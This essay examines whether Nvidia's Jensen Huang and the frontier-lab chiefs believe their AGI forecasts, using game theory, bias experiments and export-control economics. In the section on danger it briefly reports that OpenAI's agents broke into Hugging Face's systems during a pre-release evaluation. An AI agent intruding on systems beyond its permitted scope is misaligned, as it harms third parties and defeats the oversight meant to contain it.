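# Do Nvidia and the frontier AI labs believe what they say about how soon AGI will come?

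## What Nvidia and the frontier labs say about how soon AGI will come

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. There is no agreed test for it, and the companies that hope to build it define it differently. Those companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs because they train the most capable models. Their chief executives have said for some years that AGI, or something close to it, is at most a few years away. Nvidia sells the chips that power many of these models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, tells the public and the US government that engineers can control AI, that existing law can govern it, and that forecasts of catastrophe have no scientific basis.

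Nvidia and the frontier labs each have a great deal of money at stake in being believed, and critics of each suspect it of saying what suits its business. Their statements in 2026 are closer on some points than their quarrel suggests.

### Huang on doom, speed and AGI

Huang made his case in several interviews and appearances between July and October 2026. In July he told Mike Allen, in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He urged the Trump administration to hear more than "one or two" chief executives and not to base policy on "science fiction". He thought the greater danger was that frightened workers and companies would avoid AI. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that at a G20 event in September, Huang asked governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic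 harm" rather than "hypothetical, theoretical harm", and compared AI to cars, which can become safer as they advance.

Huang's best-known line came on 18 September, in answer to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had written on social media that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Huang said of the year 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world" (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He called such predictions "not grounded in science". He also saw no need for new rules, since US law on product liability and unauthorized entry already applies.

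Five days later the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Huang about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing societal collapse. Huang dismissed that figure as unscientific too. Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had already called such numbers a "wild guess", because the evidence is too thin to calculate them. Thin evidence is as much of a problem for an estimate of 0% as for one of 10%. Huang's zero is also for a different event, the end of the world by 2030, whereas Hinton's estimate, as Scribner gives it, is for a lesser disaster with no deadline.

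Huang accepts that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) misbehave, but he denies that this points towards extinction. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts that remark with his later figure of 0%. The two are just about compatible, because the August advice depends on how the labs see their own situation. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he went further with Klein, saying that if labs insist nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". He has also called safety "paramount". On 28 September Nvidia released software that confines AI agents and halts any that overstep their permissions.

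Huang has also declared twice in 2026 that AGI is already here. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). The second time, he posted on X in the first weekend of September, in response to news that OpenAI had trained its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia's hardware (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*).

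He explained what he meant at the All-In Summit, a technology conference held the same month. He said he needs a self-driving car to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that with a tenth of the human accident rate it is already superintelligent in that narrow domain. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the event, adds that he counted protein synthesis and virtual screening (the computer search for promising drug molecules) among the domains where AI is "already there".

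This definition leaves out the "general" in AGI. Machines have surpassed people in narrow domains since at least 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Huang's post about Astra, a general-purpose model, fits the ordinary meaning of AGI better but is hard to reconcile with the car example. Huang did not say in any of these statements when AI will do most cognitive work as well as skilled humans, so his claim that "AGI has arrived" can't be compared with the labs' forecast dates.

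Huang resigned on 12 November amid a personal scandal, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. In his most recent remarks, on 2 December, he told Nvidia's conference in Washington that "all of this realization" had reached the industry in three or four years and was "happening really, really fast", according to The Standard's *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (2026). Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, told the same conference that investment so far was tiny compared with the opportunity that "superintelligence" computing would bring, according to Znews' *Nvidia đưa máy tính lên không gian* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Nvidia would not talk this way to its customers if it expected little to change before mid-century.

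### Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his latest view on 30 November 2026 in an essay calling for slower AI development. His concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. He wrote that today's AI cannot do this without human involvement but may be able to in the near future, and he considers the full version "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his proposals, reports these statements. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes passages in which he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and said he believes AI can be built safely.

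"Near future" is vague, but some evidence bears on the timing. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. This supports Amodei's claim that the loop of AI improving AI has begun. It doesn't show how much further the technology must advance before the loop can run without people, since choosing which problems to work on is not a well-specified task.

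For dates one has to go back to 2025 and before. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, collected the best-known statements:

- Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026".
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".
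- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI "probably three to five years away".

The three statements are different kinds of claim, though people often quote them together as if they agreed. Amodei named the earliest date he thought possible, so if that date passes without AGI, it does little to show he was wrong. Altman talked about knowing how to build AGI and gave no date. A company can know how to build something and still need many years and a great deal of money to do it. Only Hassabis gave a range and called it likely. Counted from 2025, it runs from 2028 to 2030.

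The targets also differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Amodei instead compares AI's intellect with a Nobel laureate's, a standard that is more demanding in science than in, say, office administration. A system might meet one of these definitions years before the other.

Altman's and Hassabis's remarks should not be treated as current forecasts at the end of 2026. More recent statements from both companies point in the same direction but don't give a year. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a piece on the same day as Amodei's essay. Znews reports that they argued for limits on how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed those of humans. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

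### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case against the labs' view of AI, and Huang's position resembles theirs at first sight. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) proposes treating AI as one more general-purpose technology. It counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still have large effects. It rejects both utopian and dystopian visions because they treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

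They argue that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades, even if the models improve every few months. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adoption follows, when individuals begin to make simple apps with the tool, and then adaptation, when people and organisations reorganise their work around it. These stages run on different timescales, and rapid progress in the first does not mean rapid progress in the last. Narayanan, in slides that share the essay's title, adds that tests of a model do not measure whether the products built on it are useful.

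So the date of AGI matters much less than the labs suppose. In a May 2025 post titled "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor say that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts. Their thesis therefore does not depend on models being weak. When many readers accepted it after the disappointing release of GPT-5, the two replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who changed their mind for that reason might have misunderstood the thesis.

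Huang shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's views. He also thinks that people will remain in charge and that ordinary engineering will make AI safer, and he makes AGI sound less dramatic, as they do, by announcing that it is already here without any upheaval. But he differs from them in at least three ways. They expect AI's effects to be slow, while he tells customers and officials that the change is very fast. *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", while Huang says that it exists in narrow domains, and his company sells computers for it. Huang also puts the risk at zero, which leaves no uncertainty to reduce, while Narayanan and Kapoor analyse the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal and to build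 resilience against catastrophe.

The comparison is less clear on regulation. According to an Aalborg University summary written for a course on AI governance, the two authors hold that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control, which is close to Huang's view. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, stresses that their argument does not extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes or job losses. Huang's remark about "actual" harm at the G20 event seems to leave room for such laws, but he rejected new rules when CBS News raised them a few days later.

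### Timing, disruption and danger

This dispute mixes together three logically separate questions: when AGI will arrive, how much it will disrupt work and society, and how dangerous it will be. AGI could arrive next year but spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or arrive in 2050 and be lethal. Someone can also believe that AGI will come soon and cause great upheaval, yet still expect a good outcome, which is what most of the lab leaders hope for.

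Nvidia and the frontier labs hardly disagree about timing, but they define AGI differently. Huang uses the word for something that already exists, Amodei expects AI to build its own successors in the near future, and neither describes a technology that needs decades to mature. Huang has not given a date for AI that does most cognitive work. If he did, it might be later than the labs' date.

Nvidia and the frontier labs partly disagree about disruption. Both promise enormous change, but Huang denies that it will include mass unemployment and argues that AI will create jobs. At the All-In Summit he listed forecasts he considers refuted, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that half of entry-level jobs would vanish within months, and that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months. The last is a weaker example than he made it sound. The forecast may well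 have failed for the industry as a whole, but AI writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic.

The main disagreement is over danger, and it is sharpest on recursive self-improvement. At the summit, Huang described this as a set of reasonable techniques in which a model learns from examples in its prompt, accumulates skills, reviews its own mistakes and practises on artificial data, and engineers later retrain the underlying model on what it has gathered. In his view, some people have weaponized the term to suggest a process that spirals out of control. He said a company may do all this in-house but must evaluate and test a product before releasing it. Amodei uses the full version of the term more narrowly, for a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. Huang's description neither includes that case nor rules it out.

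Huang and Amodei also place the safeguard at different points. Huang's checks come before release. Amodei worries about what a model does inside the lab while it helps to build the next one, and he wants the law to impose a waiting period at that stage. The summer's most serious incident supports Amodei's position. In July, during an evaluation before any release, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nvidia's Justin Boitano said that its new safety software could have prevented the breach if labs had used it "for model evaluation early on", and in saying so he conceded that a check at release comes too late for some failures. The incident did not come close to causing extinction, though, so Huang can accept everything about it and still put that risk at zero.

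### Why officials need to know

The US government takes advice from the people who make these claims. President Trump often consults Huang on how to manage AI, according to VietNamNet's *'Chúng tôi yêu ông, Jensen'* (2026), and Huang agrees with Trump that the industry needs no further guardrails. Axios notes that Huang's good relations with the administration have coincided with policy wins for Nvidia, including permission to resume some chip exports to China. In December 2025 Trump allowed the company to sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" there, though it still cannot sell them its most advanced chips.

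Whether selling advanced chips to China is wise depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing to AGI, say it assumes, among other things, that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. An official who believes both has reason to treat every advanced chip that reaches China as a matter of national security. If AI spreads as electricity did, chips are more like ordinary trade goods, and Huang has a better case that the world should build on American technology. The right rules for the labs depend more on how dangerous AI is than on when AGI arrives. Product liability applies only after harm occurs, which is enough for faulty products but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

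On 3 December 2026 Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which was examining export controls. Its chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, Huang agreed that "America must win the global AI competition" and called this imperative for national security (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not mention AGI there, and he gave the senators no forecast of what the chips in question would make possible, or when.

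## Sincerity, strategy and self-deception, and how evidence tells them apart

A company's view of AI often suits its business, but that doesn't show whether its leaders believe it. A chief executive can profit from a forecast whether he made it up recently or has believed it for years. A forecast is sincere if it matches what the speaker believes, even if that belief is poorly founded or AGI doesn't arrive when he predicts.

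### Five ways to arrive at a convenient forecast

Someone who makes a convenient forecast may have weighed the evidence and come to believe it. Huang has spent more than thirty years building computer hardware, and an engineer with that career might well conclude that people can learn to control powerful machines. Nvidia would gain from his saying so however he came to believe it, so the gain alone can't show that he reasoned badly.

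A liar says what he believes to be false and wants others to accept it. An executive who privately expects AGI around 2045 but tells investors it is three years away is lying, even if AGI does arrive three years later. He is harder to judge if he says only that AGI could come "as early as" three years from now. Suppose he puts the chance at 1% and chose the phrase so that investors would hear a prediction. His words are literally true, but an investor who relies on them is no better off than if he had lied. Amodei used the same phrase about 2026, and the wording alone doesn't show what probability he had in mind.

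In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitters from liars. A liar must think he knows the truth, because he is steering people away from it. A bullshitter picks his words to suit his purpose and doesn't care whether they are true, though they may be. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who declares that the Founding Fathers had divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot and isn't trying to change anyone's view of American history.

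Frankfurt thought that public life encourages talk that is indifferent to truth, because public figures often have to speak on subjects they know little about. The heads of AI companies are in this position, since interviewers keep asking them when AGI will come and nobody knows. Huang's post that "AGI has arrived" may be an example, if he cared more about complimenting OpenAI than about whether the claim was true. But he also explained at the All-In Summit what he counts as superhuman performance, which a speaker with no concern for the truth would have little reason to do. Altman's remark that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, which gave no date, is just as hard to classify.

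In motivated reasoning, a person comes to believe something partly because it is convenient. A researcher who owns shares in the lab he works for might accept a new model's good test result at face value, but look for a flaw in the test when the result is bad. He never writes anything he thinks is false, but his estimate of when AGI will arrive drifts towards the date that would make him rich. An Nvidia manager might similarly read studies of dangerous AI behaviour far more sceptically than studies of the jobs AI creates. Neither would notice the bias, because many tests and studies do have flaws.

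In a selection effect, the belief comes before the job. People who expect AGI soon have an unusually strong reason to found or join a lab, and those who stop expecting it have a reason to leave. Someone who feared that advanced chips would help to end the world would be unlikely to apply for a job selling them. Spamann (2024) reports that lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their own side. Selection may contribute to this too, because lawyers choose which side to work for, and a lawyer may take a case because he is already confident in it.

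Selection can make a whole company agree without anyone in it reasoning badly. Suppose that a thousand engineers honestly forecast when AGI will arrive, that their forecasts are spread evenly between five and fifty years away, and that the hundred with the shortest forecasts go to work at labs. Everyone at the labs would expect AGI within ten years, while the average engineer would expect it in 27 or 28. The labs' staff would be sincere, but their agreement would not be evidence that the other engineers are wrong.

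These five cases differ in what would happen if the opposite forecast became the profitable one:

| How the forecast arose | Does the speaker believe it? | If the opposite forecast became profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Considered belief | Yes | He would go on believing it |
| Lie | No | His statement would change, but his belief would not |
| Indifference to truth | He hasn't asked himself | His statement would change |
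| Motivated reasoning | Yes | His belief would drift towards the new answer |
| Selection effect | Yes | He would keep the belief and might leave the job |

A person can therefore be both sincere and self-interested. A motivated reasoner is both, and so is a lab founder who has sincerely expected AGI since his student days and now strategically repeats the forecast at every meeting with investors because it raises money. An executive may also honestly expect AGI in ten years but say five, or believe his forecast while his press office doesn't care whether it is true.

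### An experiment on interest and honest belief

Motivated reasoning is the hardest of the five to demonstrate in real companies, because nobody assigns people to Nvidia or Anthropic at random. In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues randomly assigned people to the two sides of a lawsuit to test whether being given a side could change what a person honestly expected.

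*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes the design. Both members of each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew they had the same information. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded the plaintiff, and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000 of the true figure. The pair then had thirty minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid notional legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

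The researchers varied only when participants learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant. Some learned before they read the testimony, and others learned after they had read it and guessed the award. The researchers reasoned that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to skew an unbiased estimate afterwards.

Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached a deal less often than pairs who learned them after the reading, when they had already made their guesses without a side to favour. Autor adds that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in the pairs' perceptions. This suggests that learning the roles early caused deadlock by changing how people saw the case.

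In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997, *Creating Convergence*) assigned 98 business students their roles before they read the case, and rewarded accurate guesses of the award with money or points towards a grade. In the ordinary condition, plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', a gap of about 70% of the real award. Because only accurate guesses were rewarded, the students had no reason to skew theirs in favour of their own side, so the gap is better evidence of biased belief than of bluffing.

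Before they guessed, the other students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero given the spread of the answers. They settled in 96% of pairs, compared with 65% among students who made no list. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, so it makes sense that people who have to consider the weaknesses in their own case would be less prone to it.

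Other work supports the general finding but suggests that the original estimate of the effect of timing was too large. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people were assigned roles in a case and then gave their own verdicts, which leaned towards those roles. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when participants knew their roles early. But the effect of timing was much smaller, and a Bayesian comparison favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as a success, because the effect was in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of it. So interest can shift honest beliefs, but these studies don't establish precisely how much.

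Students who play a litigant for half an hour also differ greatly from executives with fortunes at stake. Experience might protect the executives from self-deception. Babcock and colleagues doubt it, because people would learn only after losing repeatedly and blaming their own judgement rather than the judges. AGI forecasters get even less correction than litigants, because there is no final verdict on their forecasts until AGI arrives.

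In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein had also tried telling participants about the bias, but it made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think they were immune themselves. Nvidia and the labs may likewise recognize each other's bias but miss their own.

### Cheap talk

Most public remarks about AGI are cheap talk, meaning that speakers face no penalty for making them and listeners cannot verify them. A listener can still learn something from cheap talk if the two sides' interests are close enough. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, and the receiver tends to do better the more the two want the same thing.

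A small example with invented numbers shows why. A company knows how many years away AGI is, while an official knows only that every date within the next twenty years is equally likely. The official wants to plan for the true date. The company wants him to plan for a date two years earlier, perhaps because urgency brings subsidies. The further the planned date is from the one each wants, the less satisfied each is.

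1. Exact dates don't work. If the official took each stated date at face value, a company that knew the answer was ten years would say eight. The official would see this coming and add two, so the company would say six, and before long the number would mean nothing.
2. Two vague messages can work. The official takes "soon" to mean anything up to fourteen years and plans for the middle of that range, seven. He takes "late" to mean fourteen to twenty years and plans for seventeen.
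3. The company then has no reason to cheat. If the true date is exactly fourteen years away, it wants a plan for twelve, which is halfway between seven and seventeen, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. If AGI is nearer than that, it prefers the plan for seven and truthfully says "soon". If AGI is further off, it prefers the plan for seventeen and truthfully says "late".

In this example, the line between "soon" and "late" falls at 10 + 2*b* years, where *b* is the number of years by which the company wants the plan brought forward. If *b* is four, the line is at eighteen years, and "soon" covers nearly every possible date. If *b* is five or more, "soon" covers every possible date, and the official learns nothing from the company.

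The official also reacts more strongly to the inconvenient message. Before the company speaks, his best guess is ten years. He lowers it to seven if the company says "soon", the convenient message, and raises it to seventeen if it says "late", the inconvenient one. A sensible listener reacts more to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, because the speaker would make it in fewer circumstances.

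This official knows which way the company is biased and by how much, whereas outsiders disagree about both for Nvidia and the labs. In the model, the company also knows the true date, which no real company does. And talk can fail to inform even when speaker and listener have similar interests, because a speaker everyone ignores has no reason to choose his words carefully.

### Costly signals

Actions can inform a listener when words cannot, but only if the action is harder for someone whose message would be false, a condition people often overlook. Michael Spence set it out in his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Each year of schooling costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling and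 1 to everyone else.

If employers ask for one and a half years of school, a less productive worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't go. A more productive worker would spend 0.75 to gain 1, so he does. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the school taught nothing useful. Any requirement between one and two years has this result. Everybody would meet a lower requirement, and nobody would meet a higher one.

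An expensive signal is good evidence of a quality only if it costs more for someone who lacks that quality, and the reward for sending it is too small to tempt him. Suppose a lab delays a profitable model, saying it is dangerous. The delay costs $1 billion in sales, and a reputation for honesty about danger is worth $600 million. A chief executive who doesn't believe in the danger would lose $400 million overall by delaying, so he would release the model. One who does believe in it, and values the harm he expects to avoid at $700 million, would gain $300 million overall, so he would delay. The delay is then good evidence of belief. If the reputation were worth $1.5 billion, both would delay, and an outsider couldn't tell them apart.

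Nvidia could send a comparable signal by promising to pay for the damage from any catastrophe, short of extinction, that its chips made possible. An executive sure that no such catastrophe would happen would expect the promise to cost nothing, while one with private doubts would find it alarming.

Some statements carry a penalty for lying, so as evidence of what the speaker believes they fall between cheap talk and expensive acts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older models by Grossman and Milgrom, in which a speaker may withhold information but cannot lie about it. Silence is informative in those models because a speaker with good news would disclose it. That reasoning helps less with AGI, since Huang gave the senators no date but may not have had one.

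*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* explores how a speaker can also make claims more credible by wasting money. Companies rarely do this. A data centre that pays for itself with today's products would make sense even for an owner with no view on AGI, so its price alone is little evidence of what the owner believes.

### Weighing evidence with likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. In its odds form it is

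odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if an executive believes his stated short timeline for AGI, divided by the probability of seeing it if he doesn't. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that he believes it. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

In a hypothetical case, an executive tells a conference that AGI is three years away, and we start with a 50% probability that he believes it. The chance that he would say so in public is 95% if he believes it and 90% if he doesn't, because the forecast helps him raise money. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so his statement raises the probability that he is sincere from 50% to about 51%.

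Then a private message comes to light in which the executive urges a co-founder to turn down a lucrative ten-year contract because AGI will arrive long before the contract ends. Suppose a believer would have a 20% chance of writing such a message and a non-believer a 5% chance. The ratio is 4, so the odds of sincerity rise to about 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. The message is far better evidence than the speech, even though a believer would probably not have written it.

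Finding no such message would also have been evidence. Believers write no such message 80% of the time and non-believers 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.84, and the probability of belief falls to 47%. Anyone who would count the message as strong evidence of belief has to become slightly less confident if a search doesn't find one.

Multiplying the ratios for several items works only if the items are independent once we know whether the executive is sincere. Suppose he sent the same message to a second colleague an hour later. Someone who has written a message once is likely to repeat it whether he means it or not. If the chance of a repeat is 90% for a believer and 75% for a non-believer, the second message has a ratio of only 1.2. It raises the probability from 81% to about 84%, rather than the 94% that multiplying by 4 again would give.

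The same mistake can make repetition look like additional evidence. Ten interviews, each with a ratio of 1.06, would seem to raise the probability from 50% to about 63%. If the executive used the same talking points in all ten, they are hardly stronger evidence than one interview. Fifty employees of a lab who share a forecast also provide less evidence than fifty independent witnesses would, because the lab attracted people who already held it. When lawyers in a lawsuit choose which messages to publish, the ratio has to account for their choice.

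The example compares people who believe a forecast with people who don't. It can't separate considered belief from motivated reasoning, because someone who has talked himself into a forecast will repeat it to his co-founder as readily as someone who reasoned well. The private message may have a ratio close to 1 when the comparison is between these two kinds of believer.

### When a speaker's motive matters

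Even if an investigator found that a company's forecast was a lie, AGI might still arrive on the forecast date. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Their argument depends on how firms behave, so it would be no weaker if Huang repeated it to sell chips. Likewise, a lab's argument that AI is speeding up AI research would be no weaker if the lab were about to sell shares.

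But most people can't check these arguments and have to take somebody's word. When a claim rests on testimony, the witness's reliability is part of the evidence, and a known bias is a good reason to discount what they say. So listeners should ignore motive when they can examine the argument themselves, but give it considerable weight when an executive simply asserts a date or cites results that outsiders can't see. Many cases are mixed. For example, METR, an outside organization, estimated Anthropic's progress from evidence that the company supplied.

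Discounting testimony means moving back towards what one would have thought without it, not adopting the opposite view. The official in the cheap-talk example knows that the company exaggerates, but hearing "soon" still lowers his estimate from ten years to seven. Evidence that a bias is common in a group also doesn't prove that a particular member has it. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, describe lawyers and law students as prone to overconfidence "on average", and tried to learn why some are more susceptible than others.

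### Four tests for the evidence

Whether the evidence concerns Nvidia or a lab, the same four tests apply to it.

Remarks that a speaker didn't expect the public to hear can reveal that he is lying or that he cares only about the impression he makes, because both kinds of speaker need an audience. But executives know that courts can obtain their emails, and a private message to a recruit or an investor may be as much of a sales pitch as a speech.

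An action is also evidence that a company believes its claims if, after counting any gain in sales or reputation, it would have cost more for a company that didn't believe them.

Consistency over time is harder to interpret, because an honest forecaster should change his mind when the evidence changes. A forecast is suspect when it changes with the company's interests rather than the evidence, for example if a lab loosens its definition of AGI just as a contract comes to depend on it. The record can also show whether the belief or the financial interest came first. Someone who published a forecast before he had a stake in it is like the participants who read the testimony before they learned their side. His interest can't have shaped the original estimate, though it may have kept him from revising it.

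The last test is whether a statement helps or harms the person who makes it, which can be hard to tell. A lab chief who warns that his product could kill people seems to speak against his interest, but critics say the warning advertises the product's power and invites rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. When Huang said that labs should shut down if nobody could control their products, he was talking about his own customers. But he believes that engineers can control AI, so he had little reason to expect the remark to lose him sales.

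## What each forecast is worth to the company that makes it

A forecast makes money for a company only if it changes what somebody does. Investors may pay more for the company's shares, engineers may accept its job offers, customers may order more, and officials may write looser or tighter rules. These groups can react differently to the same forecast. A prediction that AI will soon do the work of whole professions may please investors but also convince export-control officials that no advanced chip should leave the country.

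### Nvidia's sales to China

China and Hong Kong's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from about 26% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, shortly before the US introduced controls on advanced AI chips, to about 13% in the year that ended in January 2025, according to the company's annual reports. In May 2025 Huang told journalists in Taiwan that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). But the market was growing so quickly that Nvidia's yearly sales there, in dollars, more than doubled between those two fiscal years.

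Nvidia had designed a weakened chip, the H20, to comply with the Biden administration's export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China anyway. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025) quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia had written off about $5.5 billion and given up $15 billion of sales. Nvidia eventually booked a charge of $4.5 billion. Huang valued the whole Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

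Trump changed course that December and allowed sales of the H200, a stronger chip. The Commerce Department then began to judge applications case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number that went to customers in the US.
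- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American buyers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- Independent testers in the US had to check the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that entered the US on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

China's own government then held up imports because it wanted its companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. This was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

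On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia in Huang's absence, announced that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data-center computing in China. According to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026), Nvidia had spent years seeking more access to China and had asked, without success, to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips there. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, now spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

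### Why ordinary technology is easier to export

Export controls are easier to justify if AGI is near. Suppose they keep China two years behind. If AGI arrives in three years and gives its owner a decisive advantage, that lead is worth far more than $50 billion in annual sales. If AI spreads over thirty years, China gets the same benefits two years later, and the US gains much less from the controls.

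Huang's main argument for selling to China also works best if AI develops slowly. Developers use Nvidia's CUDA software to write programs for its chips. When more of these chips are in use, more developers write programs for them, and those programs help Nvidia sell more chips. Huang says half of the world's AI researchers are in China. He told Stratechery that if they have to build on Chinese chips, a Chinese platform could later spread around the world.

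That process would take many years, so an official who expects AGI by 2030 has little reason to care which chips programmers will prefer in 2040. In Taiwan, Huang said that the world's AI infrastructure would take five decades to build. That forecast fits his argument about platforms, and it also suits Nvidia, which hopes to supply the builders.

The same argument helps Nvidia sell chips abroad. Huang praised Trump for dropping the "AI diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to much of the world, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia's revenue from "sovereign AI", AI systems that countries build for themselves, has since more than tripled (PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*).

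The blogger thezvi (2026) replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that selling to China would be a mistake even if AI were an ordinary technology. Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it makes for China is one an American customer doesn't get. This is a good objection to selling new chips during a shortage, but it is weaker for chips Nvidia has already made for China, such as the H20s it wrote off. The H200 rules tried to address this objection by protecting American supply.

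### China compared with the rest of Nvidia's business

Nvidia can benefit from either forecast, because the belief that AGI is near also raises demand for its products. A lab that expects to build AGI within three years wants all the chips it can get, and the cloud companies that serve it want more data centers. If Huang calls AI ordinary only to sell chips, it is odd that he doesn't agree with the labs.

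Demand for AI computing is much larger than the Chinese market. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. Huang's figure of $50 billion for China is about 12% of that. If more than 12% of Nvidia's data-center sales depend on someone believing that AGI is near, Nvidia would lose more if that belief ended than if it lost all $50 billion.

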